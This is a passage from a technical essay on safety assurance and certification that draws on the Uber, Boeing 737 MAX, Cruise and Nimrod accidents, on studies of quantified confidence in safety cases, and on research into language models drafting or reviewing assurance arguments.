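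Volvo chose the variations and assumed ideal sensors, so these results don't amount to an 85 per cent success rate. The three slow impacts also look optimistic. The car was travelling at about 43 miles an hour, and according to the NTSB the system could cut its speed by at most 28 for a pedestrian, which would leave about 15. Physical tests still support the general conclusion. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, recreated the crash with a standard Volvo and a moving dummy, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it.

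With the factory braking off and its own braking suppressed, Uber relied on the operator as the fallback. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react, probably enough to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. But this operator had been looking down for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving. Uber had removed the second person from its test cars about five months earlier, partly to run more cars. It seldom checked the recordings from its operator-facing cameras, yet it had caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy in less than a year.

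People are poor at supervising automation, and the NTSB cites research showing that they get worse as failures become rarer. Better software therefore needs human intervention less often, but the human may be more likely to fail each time, so accidents may fall by a smaller proportion than software failures do.

The false claim was that the operator could replace the protection Uber had removed. A short comparison of the factory braking with its replacement would have exposed part of the problem, and a regular audit of the camera recordings the rest. Uber had no formal safety plan that required either check, and no certifier asked for such a plan, because Arizona required no application to test an automated car with a person on board.

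After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequency, agreed with Volvo on which system's braking command would take priority, and kept the factory braking on. It also removed the suppression and reported no increase in false alarms. By then it was testing at no more than 25 miles an hour, so that result may not hold at the 45 it had allowed before.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two 737 MAX airliners crashed shortly after take-off, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019. Attention soon turned to MCAS, a conventional software function that pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, an adjustable surface at the tail. It acted when the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, became too large. Like a fallback in runtime assurance, MCAS took partial control when a measurement crossed a threshold.

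MCAS took its angle-of-attack reading from one sensor at a time. Indonesian investigators found that it relied too heavily on a single sensor, and that a replacement sensor on the Lion Air aircraft that crashed had not been calibrated properly, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019). Bellamy (2019) explains that MCAS stopped when the angle fell below the threshold or the pilots moved the stabiliser themselves. If a sensor wrongly reads high, its reading may never fall below the threshold, so MCAS can activate again after the pilots have countered it.

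JATR's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) reviews how the FAA certified the aircraft's flight controls. Specialists from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities carried out the review at the FAA's request, drawing on preliminary accident reports. MCAS had no voting between sensors, and its authority was not limited enough to keep the effects of a failure in line with its hazard rating.

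Boeing had rated unintended MCAS activation in normal flight as "Major", two classes below catastrophic. According to the Indonesian report, quoted by AirInsight, this rating did not require Boeing to analyse the failure more rigorously. Boeing based the rating on the assumption that pilots would recognise a malfunction in one second and respond within another three. MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees per second, so in those four seconds the stabiliser would move about 1.1 degrees, which Boeing expected a pilot to overcome. If nobody intervened, it would reach the limit of 2.5 degrees in a little over nine seconds.

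JATR found no studies to support Boeing's assumption that pilots would respond within four seconds. In a NASA study, working airline pilots took substantially longer to respond, even to events they expected. Boeing also assumed that repeated activations were no worse than one, because the crew would fully correct the stabiliser each time. If the crew corrected only part of the movement, the next activation would add to what remained.

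Besides triggering MCAS, a wrong reading from the angle-of-attack sensor could set off other cockpit alarms that distracted the pilots from the moving stabiliser. The same fault therefore caused the harmful activation and made the pilots less able to counter it. Boeing's analysis did not adequately allow for this combination.

Boeing had analyzed sensor failures across the whole aircraft, but only for what looked like the worst case, in which one angle-of-attack sensor fails completely and the other gives a wrong reading. That case was already catastrophic before MCAS existed, so Boeing did not update the analysis when it added the function. But MCAS had made a single wrong reading, which is more likely than a double failure, much more dangerous.

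MCAS also gained authority during development. Boeing designed it for steep turns at high speed, then extended it to low speeds after flight tests revealed unacceptable behaviour near a stall. The safety assessment covered Revision C of the software requirements, which contained only the high-speed values. Revision D added the low-speed values, and the FAA certified the aircraft with Revision E. JATR found no documented safety analysis of the software after Revision C. Boeing considered high speed the critical case and saw no need to update the assessment.

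A reviewer could have caught this by comparing two revision letters, but the FAA's information on MCAS was spread over several documents, some of which did not mention the low-speed extension. The FAA had first kept the review of the MCAS safety documents for itself, then delegated it to Boeing employees authorised to act on its behalf. MCAS was also removed from the draft crew manual, so the FAA board that assessed pilot training did not fully understand the function either.

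The rules for modified aircraft added to the problem by directing attention to what had changed and what the change affected. The angle-of-attack sensors were the same as on the previous model, and MCAS did not affect them. The process had no step for examining how the sensors affected MCAS, and JATR's members recommended adding one.

The claim that pilots could always contain a wrong activation of MCAS proved false. JATR believes that a full description of the system would probably have led the FAA to require an issue paper on it. That paper would probably have revealed that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator, the surface pilots use to raise the nose.

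The runway aircraft's maker could repeat this sequence. If its safeguard can only brake, a satellite receiver that gives a false position causes a needless halt. If the maker later lets the fallback steer as well, to cover wet runways at larger heading errors, the same false position could make the safeguard steer a correctly positioned aircraft onto the grass. The hazard assessment for the braking version would no longer apply, because the same receiver could now cause a worse failure.

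### Cruise in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a Nissan with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then drove about 20 feet with her underneath. Two commissioned investigations followed, a technical one by the engineering consultancy Exponent and a legal one by the law firm Quinn Emanuel. Cruise (2024) filed both reports with a California regulator, with parts of Exponent's redacted.

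Exponent concluded that the car may not have been able to avoid the first impact, and that a human driver probably couldn't have either. The serious safeguard failure came after that impact. The car was designed to make an emergency stop after a more severe collision and to pull over into the outermost lane after a less severe one. It chose between these responses partly by estimating where the impact had occurred.

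The car took this estimate from its tracking of nearby objects, but it had been tracking the woman only intermittently since within a second of the Nissan hitting her. Just before the Cruise car hit her, its laser sensors could detect only her raised leg. The system wrongly classified the collision as a side impact and chose to pull over. The car was already in the outermost lane, but its map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so it set off to find an acceptable place to stop.

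According to Exponent's timings, the car stood still for only about a twentieth of a second before moving again. It reached 7.7 miles an hour. The system briefly detected her legs but neither classified nor tracked them. The car finally stopped because one rear wheel was turning differently from the others, which the system treated as a vehicle malfunction requiring an immediate stop.

Pulling over is usually sensible, since a car stopped in a traffic lane can cause another crash or block an ambulance. But it may be the worst available action after the car has hit a person. In runtime assurance terms, the state "someone may be under the car" is outside the recoverable set for pulling over but inside the one for stopping immediately. Choosing between the two therefore requires good evidence about the surroundings, which the car lacked. Exponent notes that an attentive driver would have known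 that some impact had occurred and would not have driven on without investigating.

Cruise could have made staying put the default after any impact the car could not identify. A needless stop would block a lane for some minutes, but moving wrongly can kill someone. The runway aircraft's maker faces a similar choice if it has the aircraft leave the runway before halting, to protect landing traffic. Moving would be dangerous if the aircraft had hit a ground worker or damaged its landing gear, so the maker would need a separate rule for halts after an impact.

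The false claim was that pulling over would leave everyone safer than staying still. Someone would have had to justify that claim to complete a table listing each fallback against the situations in which it might begin, with a row for a person touching or under the car. Tests could then have checked whether the car recognised the situation when its sensors could see only part of the person. Cruise had driven more than five million miles without injuring a pedestrian, so its driving record contained no real case of this kind and could not have replaced the table or the tests.

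Regulators then had trouble finding out what had happened. By the next morning, more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging, including some who briefed officials that day. Quinn Emanuel reports that Cruise's representatives planned to play a 45-second video that showed the dragging and let the "video speak for itself". They did not mention the dragging unless someone asked. In three of the meetings, connection problems probably kept officials from seeing the video clearly.

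The federal road safety regulator received a copy of the full video within hours, and the city's police and fire departments saw it and discussed the dragging with Cruise. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said it learned of the dragging from another agency, and it suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October. Quinn Emanuel found that the evidence did not establish an intention to mislead regulators. Its lawyers interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors but no regulators, and a forensic review could not determine which video Cruise had shown the department. The firm blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude, among other things. The chief executive resigned and Cruise dismissed nine executives, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024).

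Before approving a vehicle, a certifier can have its maker agree to hand over the full log and video after any serious event, so the certifier doesn't have to depend on the maker's presentation of what happened. The maker should also give a written account of everything the vehicle did until it finally stopped. That account would help fill the gap in the UN's reporting rules about conflicts that occur while a vehicle is coming to a stop.

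### Gaps that recur

| Gap | Uber | 737 MAX | Cruise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing protection | Factory braking off and second operator removed | No comparison between sensors | No hold after an unexplained impact |
| Single or shared input | Emergency braking used the same object tracking as normal driving | One sensor triggered MCAS and could also set off distracting alarms | Collision response used tracking that had already become unreliable |
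| Unsafe fallback | A distracted operator | A crew facing several alarms | A pull-over with a person under the car |
| Outdated or absent records | No formal safety plan | Safety assessment older than the certified software | Wrong lane edge in the map |

The shared inputs are the easiest of these gaps to overlook. On paper, Uber's car had separate driving and emergency functions, and Cruise's had separate driving and collision-response functions. In both cars, the second function depended on the first one's perception, so it was least reliable when the car needed it. The Volvo braking system would have been more independent because it had its own radar and camera. An architecture diagram that shows only software modules can hide shared inputs. A certifier should ask the maker to trace each trigger back to the sensor and list every program that handles the data in between.

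Switching off a safeguard creates a different problem, because every proof and test result for it remains correct even though it is not running. The maker could also switch off the runway aircraft's monitor if its satellite receiver interfered with other equipment or if pilots of other aircraft complained about needless halts. The maker can reduce this risk by preventing the aircraft from taxiing unless the monitor is running, and by treating any change to that rule as a change to the safeguard.

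Four accidents cannot show how common any of these gaps is. These cases are well known because people died or were seriously injured and investigators published long reports. Other vehicles may have the same gaps but no accident yet, and safeguards that work well seldom attract an investigation. Estimating how much risk Uber added by disabling the factory braking would require the distance driven and the number of dangerous encounters, both with the braking on and with it off.

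The figures in the reports are easy to misuse. Uber's cars had travelled the Tempe route about 50,000 times, but one death per 50,000 trips is not a reliable rate, because that route is in the calculation only because the crash happened there, and Uber also tested on other routes and in other cities. Cruise's five million miles are also the wrong denominator for its fallback, because the relevant number is how many times a car pulled over after a collision.

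The cases also can't show what share of accidents each gap causes. The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause in Tempe and Uber's poor safety management as a contributing factor. The simulations suggest that the factory braking would probably have prevented the death even with the same inattentive operator. In Uber's own simulation, its later software braked more than four seconds before impact and avoided the crash. Since any one of these changes might have been enough, assigning each gap a percentage of the accident would be arbitrary.

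## Studies of how reviewers judge safety arguments

Structured safety arguments should help reviewers find gaps like those behind the Uber, Boeing and Cruise accidents, but researchers have hardly tested whether they do. In *Safety Cases*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins looked for serious research on whether the effort put into safety cases (assurance cases about safety) would do more good elsewhere, and found little. They describe reports from successful projects as "little more than detailed anecdotes". Better evidence is hard to get because companies rarely publish their safety cases, and no manager is likely to pay to develop the same system twice, with and without a safety case.

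Testing reviewers would be cheaper than testing whole projects. An experimenter could plant known flaws in the runway aircraft's evidence, give half the reviewers a structured argument and the other half the same reports in conventional form, and count the flaws each group found. If the structured argument raised the share of reviewers who spot a given flaw from 50 to 70 per cent, the experiment would need about 93 reviewers in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the improvement.

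### Interviews and surveys

Most of the existing evidence comes from practitioners' own accounts. Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill (2015), in *Current Practices in Constructing and Evaluating Assurance Cases With Applications to Aviation*, a report for NASA, collected twelve examples of assurance cases in use across several industries. Their second report, *Understanding What It Means for Assurance Cases to "Work"* (2017), examined whether assurance cases are effective. According to Habli and colleagues, it identified seven claims about their benefits, including that they are more comprehensive than conventional methods alone and offer a more efficient route to certification. The evidence for these claims came entirely from interviews and from a literature with very few systematic studies. Habli and colleagues also consider the claims too broad to test. "More comprehensive", for example, could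 mean that engineers find more hazards or only that they write more down.

Sunil Nair and colleagues (2015) surveyed 52 practitioners in 15 countries. Respondents often relied on checklists and expert judgement to assess safety evidence, and mostly checked its completeness by hand. In *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018), Cheng and colleagues interviewed nine practitioners and safety experts. The interviewees found assurance cases useful for communicating across disciplines but complained of a shortage of experienced people.

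These studies show how people work and what they value, but not whether those people approve the right systems. A clear diagram might even make a weak argument easier to accept.

### Putting a number on confidence

Some researchers want to replace part of the reviewer's judgement with a calculation. The reviewer scores each piece of evidence, and a formula combines the scores into a single confidence figure for the top claim. Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, examined twelve such techniques for NASA. They reproduced the inventors' examples where they could, then changed them slightly to see whether the results still made sense. Nine of the twelve techniques gave implausible results in some cases. Of the other three, two had no worked example they could reproduce, and one had an example they could not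 usefully vary.

One counterexample concerns a system with 21 hazards. The technique scores, from 0 to 1, how strongly the evidence supports the claim that engineers have dealt with all of them.

| Version of the argument | Calculated support | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Good evidence for all 21 hazards | 0.801 | Acceptable |
| Strongly unfavourable evidence for one hazard | 0.765 | Acceptable |
| The same unfavourable evidence, with 19 of the other hazards counted as one | 0.079 | Unacceptable |

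In the second row, the good evidence for 20 hazards outweighs the bad evidence for the remaining one, although that one hazard could cause an accident by itself. The third row describes the same system and evidence, so an applicant could turn a rejection into an approval by dividing one hazard into 19.

Graydon and Holloway tested another technique by cutting the confidence that the list of hazards was complete from 99.9 to 0.1 per cent. The calculated confidence in the system's safety fell only from 90.0 to 86.4 per cent.

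Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) have since defended quantified confidence in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*. They agree that many of these results are implausible, but attribute them to the order of the techniques' steps. In their own method, reviewers first look for defeaters and resolve them, then judge whether every claim is true and the reasoning valid. They calculate confidence only if the argument passes both stages, so the unfavourable evidence in the second row would end the review before any calculation. The method also multiplies confidence in a conclusion by confidence in the side claim that justifies the reasoning step. In the second example, a hazard list with 0.1 per cent confidence would then reduce confidence in safety to about 0.09 per cent.

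This deals with the most extreme cases, but it leaves the main decision to a person, who must judge each claim true or false. A reviewer who is 70 per cent confident in the wet-braking figures may still let them pass. If the other seven claims in the runway argument each get 95 per cent and the formula takes an average, the result is 92 per cent. Bloomfield and Rushby expect the calculation to reveal such weak claims, but reviewers will see them only if they look at the individual figures as well as the overall one.

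Their answer on dividing hazards is less convincing. In their example, two claims with 95 and 50 per cent confidence average 72.5 per cent. Replacing the first claim with ten smaller ones, each at 95 per cent, raises the average to 90.9 per cent. They call this contrived, because a tenth of a test campaign justifies less confidence than the whole campaign. That is true of test campaigns, but someone who is 95 per cent confident that engineers have eliminated all ten hazards in a group must be at least 95 per cent confident about each one. Splitting the group therefore raises the average, and a certifier should ask for the calculation with the hazards grouped in more than one way.

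Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend their earlier formulas for calculating overall confidence in an argument for general use. One formula multiplied the confidence in each claim, and a more cautious one subtracted the doubt about each claim from 100 per cent. For eight claims at 95 per cent confidence, the results are 66 and 60 per cent. They keep falling as an argument gains levels, almost regardless of its content.

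The case for numbers is stronger when they are used as an aid to decisions. Words are ambiguous too. Officials interpreted "fair chance" in different ways before the Bay of Pigs invasion. However, managers relied on misleading risk figures before the Challenger disaster, while engineers had serious concerns about the seals.

One formula they cite shows why a reviewer's doubt matters so much:

*R* = *P* × *R*₁ + (1 − *P*) × *R*₂.

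Here *P* is the probability that the safety argument is correct, *R*₁ is the risk if it is, and *R*₂ is the risk if it isn't. The runway argument gave an *R*₁ of 8 × 10⁻¹⁰ accidents per hour. A pessimistic value for *R*₂ is 10⁻⁵ per hour, which assumes that the safeguard never works if the argument is wrong, so every demand on it ends in an accident. A reviewer who is 95 per cent confident in the argument should expect about 5 × 10⁻⁷ accidents per hour, 500 times the limit. Meeting the limit would take 99.998 per cent confidence, which no reviewer could justify from reading documents. The maker would do better to reduce *R*₂, for instance by lowering the taxiing speed so an undetected mistake does less harm.

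Experiments provide little support for any of the formulas. Graydon and Holloway describe an experiment in which 31 master's students rated steps in an argument on a five-point scale. When a student rated the same step twice, the ratings typically differed by 0.6 to 1.0 points, depending on the type of step. The results of the technique being tested differed from the students' ratings by about as much, but the experimenters had used the same data to set it up. In a survey about another technique, 13 of 21 safety experts agreed that it would make assessments more accurate, and the other eight were neutral. The experts had seen a presentation of the technique, but no measurements of its accuracy.

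Graydon and Holloway suggest more demanding tests. Different reviewers should reach similar figures for the same argument, different acceptable arguments for the same system should produce similar figures, and systems with higher figures should have fewer accidents. Until a technique passes these tests, a certifier can use it to find weak claims, but not as grounds for approval.

### The Nimrod safety case

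On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after mid-air refuelling, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably leaked onto a hot air duct. BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence project team had completed the aircraft's safety case the year before. In his 2009 review for the British government, the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the danger.

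The Nimrod Review found that the people involved assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for more than 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork. BAE Systems left over 40 per cent of the hazards open and about 30 per cent unclassified, yet presented the work as complete. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, supported the sign-off without properly checking BAE Systems' reports.

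The Nimrod's service record was weaker evidence than it seemed. Even decades without such a fire support only a claim of a modestly low failure rate, and past flying hours are a poorer guide to future risk if seals age or crews start refuelling in the air more often. A manufacturer could likewise overrate the record of a runway network that has taxied for years in good weather.

Critics argue more generally that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for supporting evidence and explain away the rest, which psychologists call confirmation bias. Habli and colleagues consider this a credible objection to safety cases. They cite the safety researcher Nancy Leveson, who has suggested that safety cases may do harm even if their cost is ignored. An applicant who needs approval has a strong incentive to think this way, although the format doesn't force anyone to.

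The simplest remedy is to have someone argue that the system is unsafe. BlackBerry QNX, which makes operating systems for safety-critical products, asks engineers to do this and then tries to eliminate each of their arguments. For the runway aircraft, a challenger might say that the braking tests were accurate but took place on new concrete, so they don't support the claim about worn runways. Haddon-Cave proposed renaming the safety case a "risk case" to direct attention to what could go wrong.

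Independent challengers with access to raw data can check more than what the applicant chose to report. Suppose the applicant reports that the monitor caught 995 of 1,000 simulated drifts. If the raw data show that only 50 of those runs were on wet runways and that all five misses were among them, the monitor missed 10 per cent of the drifts on wet runways.

All of these remedies are plausible, but the evidence for them comes mostly from experience. An experiment could compare them by planting flaws in a safety argument, then asking one group of reviewers to confirm the argument, another to attack it, and a third to attack it using the raw records.

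### Language models as authors and reviewers

A large assurance case can be hundreds of pages long, so researchers have tried using language models to draft arguments or suggest defeaters. The FAA's 2024 roadmap also mentions that AI could generate certification documents. Graydon and Lehman reviewed 14 works on the subject for NASA in *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments* (2025). Eight included an evaluation of the method, and none showed that it was effective for real safety arguments.

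Some of those studies tested the model on notation, using questions that online manuals answer. Others tested whether the model could reproduce an argument or a list of defeaters that people had written. In one, a model was given 58 claims about the Large Hadron Collider, and its output fully matched more than half of the defeaters on the human list. The examples came from papers published before the models' training data ended, so the models may have reproduced some answers from that data. The arguments were also much smaller than the argument for a real aircraft.

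Even the human list may not be a good standard. Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2026), in *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, analysed two safety experts' ratings of 171 defeaters that a model generated for a 2024 study. The defeaters concerned the collider's protection system and a car's adaptive cruise control. The experts scored each defeater from 0 to 2 separately on what the flaw was, where it lay and why it mattered. One defeater, which said that the collider's protection depended entirely on a single system for detecting stray beams, got 2 points each for what and where but only 1 for why, because its explanation was vague.

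Rohlinger and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. The values ranged from −0.02 to 0.44. The experts agreed on why the cruise-control defeaters mattered in 42 of 75 cases, or 56 per cent, compared with 57 per cent expected by chance. Kappa was low here partly because both experts gave most defeaters full marks, which made chance agreement high. Still, they disagreed on 33 of the 75 ratings, so their judgments aren't a firm standard for testing a machine.

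Rohlinger and colleagues then trained software to rate defeaters. Its average F1 score was 0.84, where 1 means no wrong or missed labels. It learned from cases where the experts agreed, which were probably the easier ones. The score measures how closely the software matches expert ratings, not whether a defeater describes a real flaw in the system. A certifier could reasonably use such software to decide which defeaters to read first, but not to discard any unread.

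The models in the earlier studies are now old, and current ones would probably score higher, but higher scores would not show how the models affect the people who use them. Graydon and Lehman point out that supervising a model's output is a different task from writing an argument, and that nobody knows how well people do it. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) also notes that methods using language models still depend on human judgement. If a model suggests 500 defeaters and a reviewer needs 20 minutes to check each one, the review takes about 167 hours. A tired reviewer may start dismissing defeaters without much thought, just as Uber's operator stopped watching the road because little usually happened on it.

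Safety cases may work by making the engineers who write them understand their system better. This point, from Habli and colleagues, is a reason to share Bloomfield's worry about software that drafts safety cases. An engineer who has to explain why 5 metres is enough room to stop on a wet runway may be more likely to notice that the friction figure is wrong than one who edits a fluent draft. It therefore seems better for engineers to write the argument and use a model to look for flaws in it. Graydon and Lehman suggest comparing models with a checklist of common defeaters, which is cheaper.

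If the maker drafts the argument with the same model that the authority uses to review it, the model may miss the same hazard both times. The authority should at least use a different model and have people list the hazards themselves before they read the maker's list.

### What an authority needs in order to audit

Habli and colleagues cite earlier work on an imbalance in skills between the people who develop safety cases and those who assess them. Auditing the runway aircraft requires knowledge of braking, satellite navigation, statistics, real-time software and machine learning, and no single inspector is likely to know all of these well. The authority can test its team's expertise by having them recalculate the monitor's trigger threshold from the maker's measurements and explain any difference from the maker's value.

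An outside adviser can still fail to check the work, as QinetiQ did on the Nimrod. On the 737 MAX, the FAA delegated the review of key safety documents to Boeing's own employees. In 2010, after Haddon-Cave's review, Britain set up a separate regulator for military flying, the Military Aviation Authority. When a maker pays for an outside assessor, the certifying authority should choose the assessor, set the questions and receive the findings directly.

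The authority needs the exact versions of the network and monitor that will fly, the simulator, the training records and the complete logs, including those from failed runs. It should also be able to run tests of its own choosing. The maker should not see the test scenarios beforehand, because it could tune the monitor to pass them.

The authority must be able to withhold approval, restrict it to dry runways and low speeds, or suspend it when service data contradict the argument, because auditors who can only comment depend on the maker to act on what they find. It also needs to be involved before the design is fixed, since refusing a finished aircraft costs the maker far more and puts the authority under pressure to accept a weak argument.
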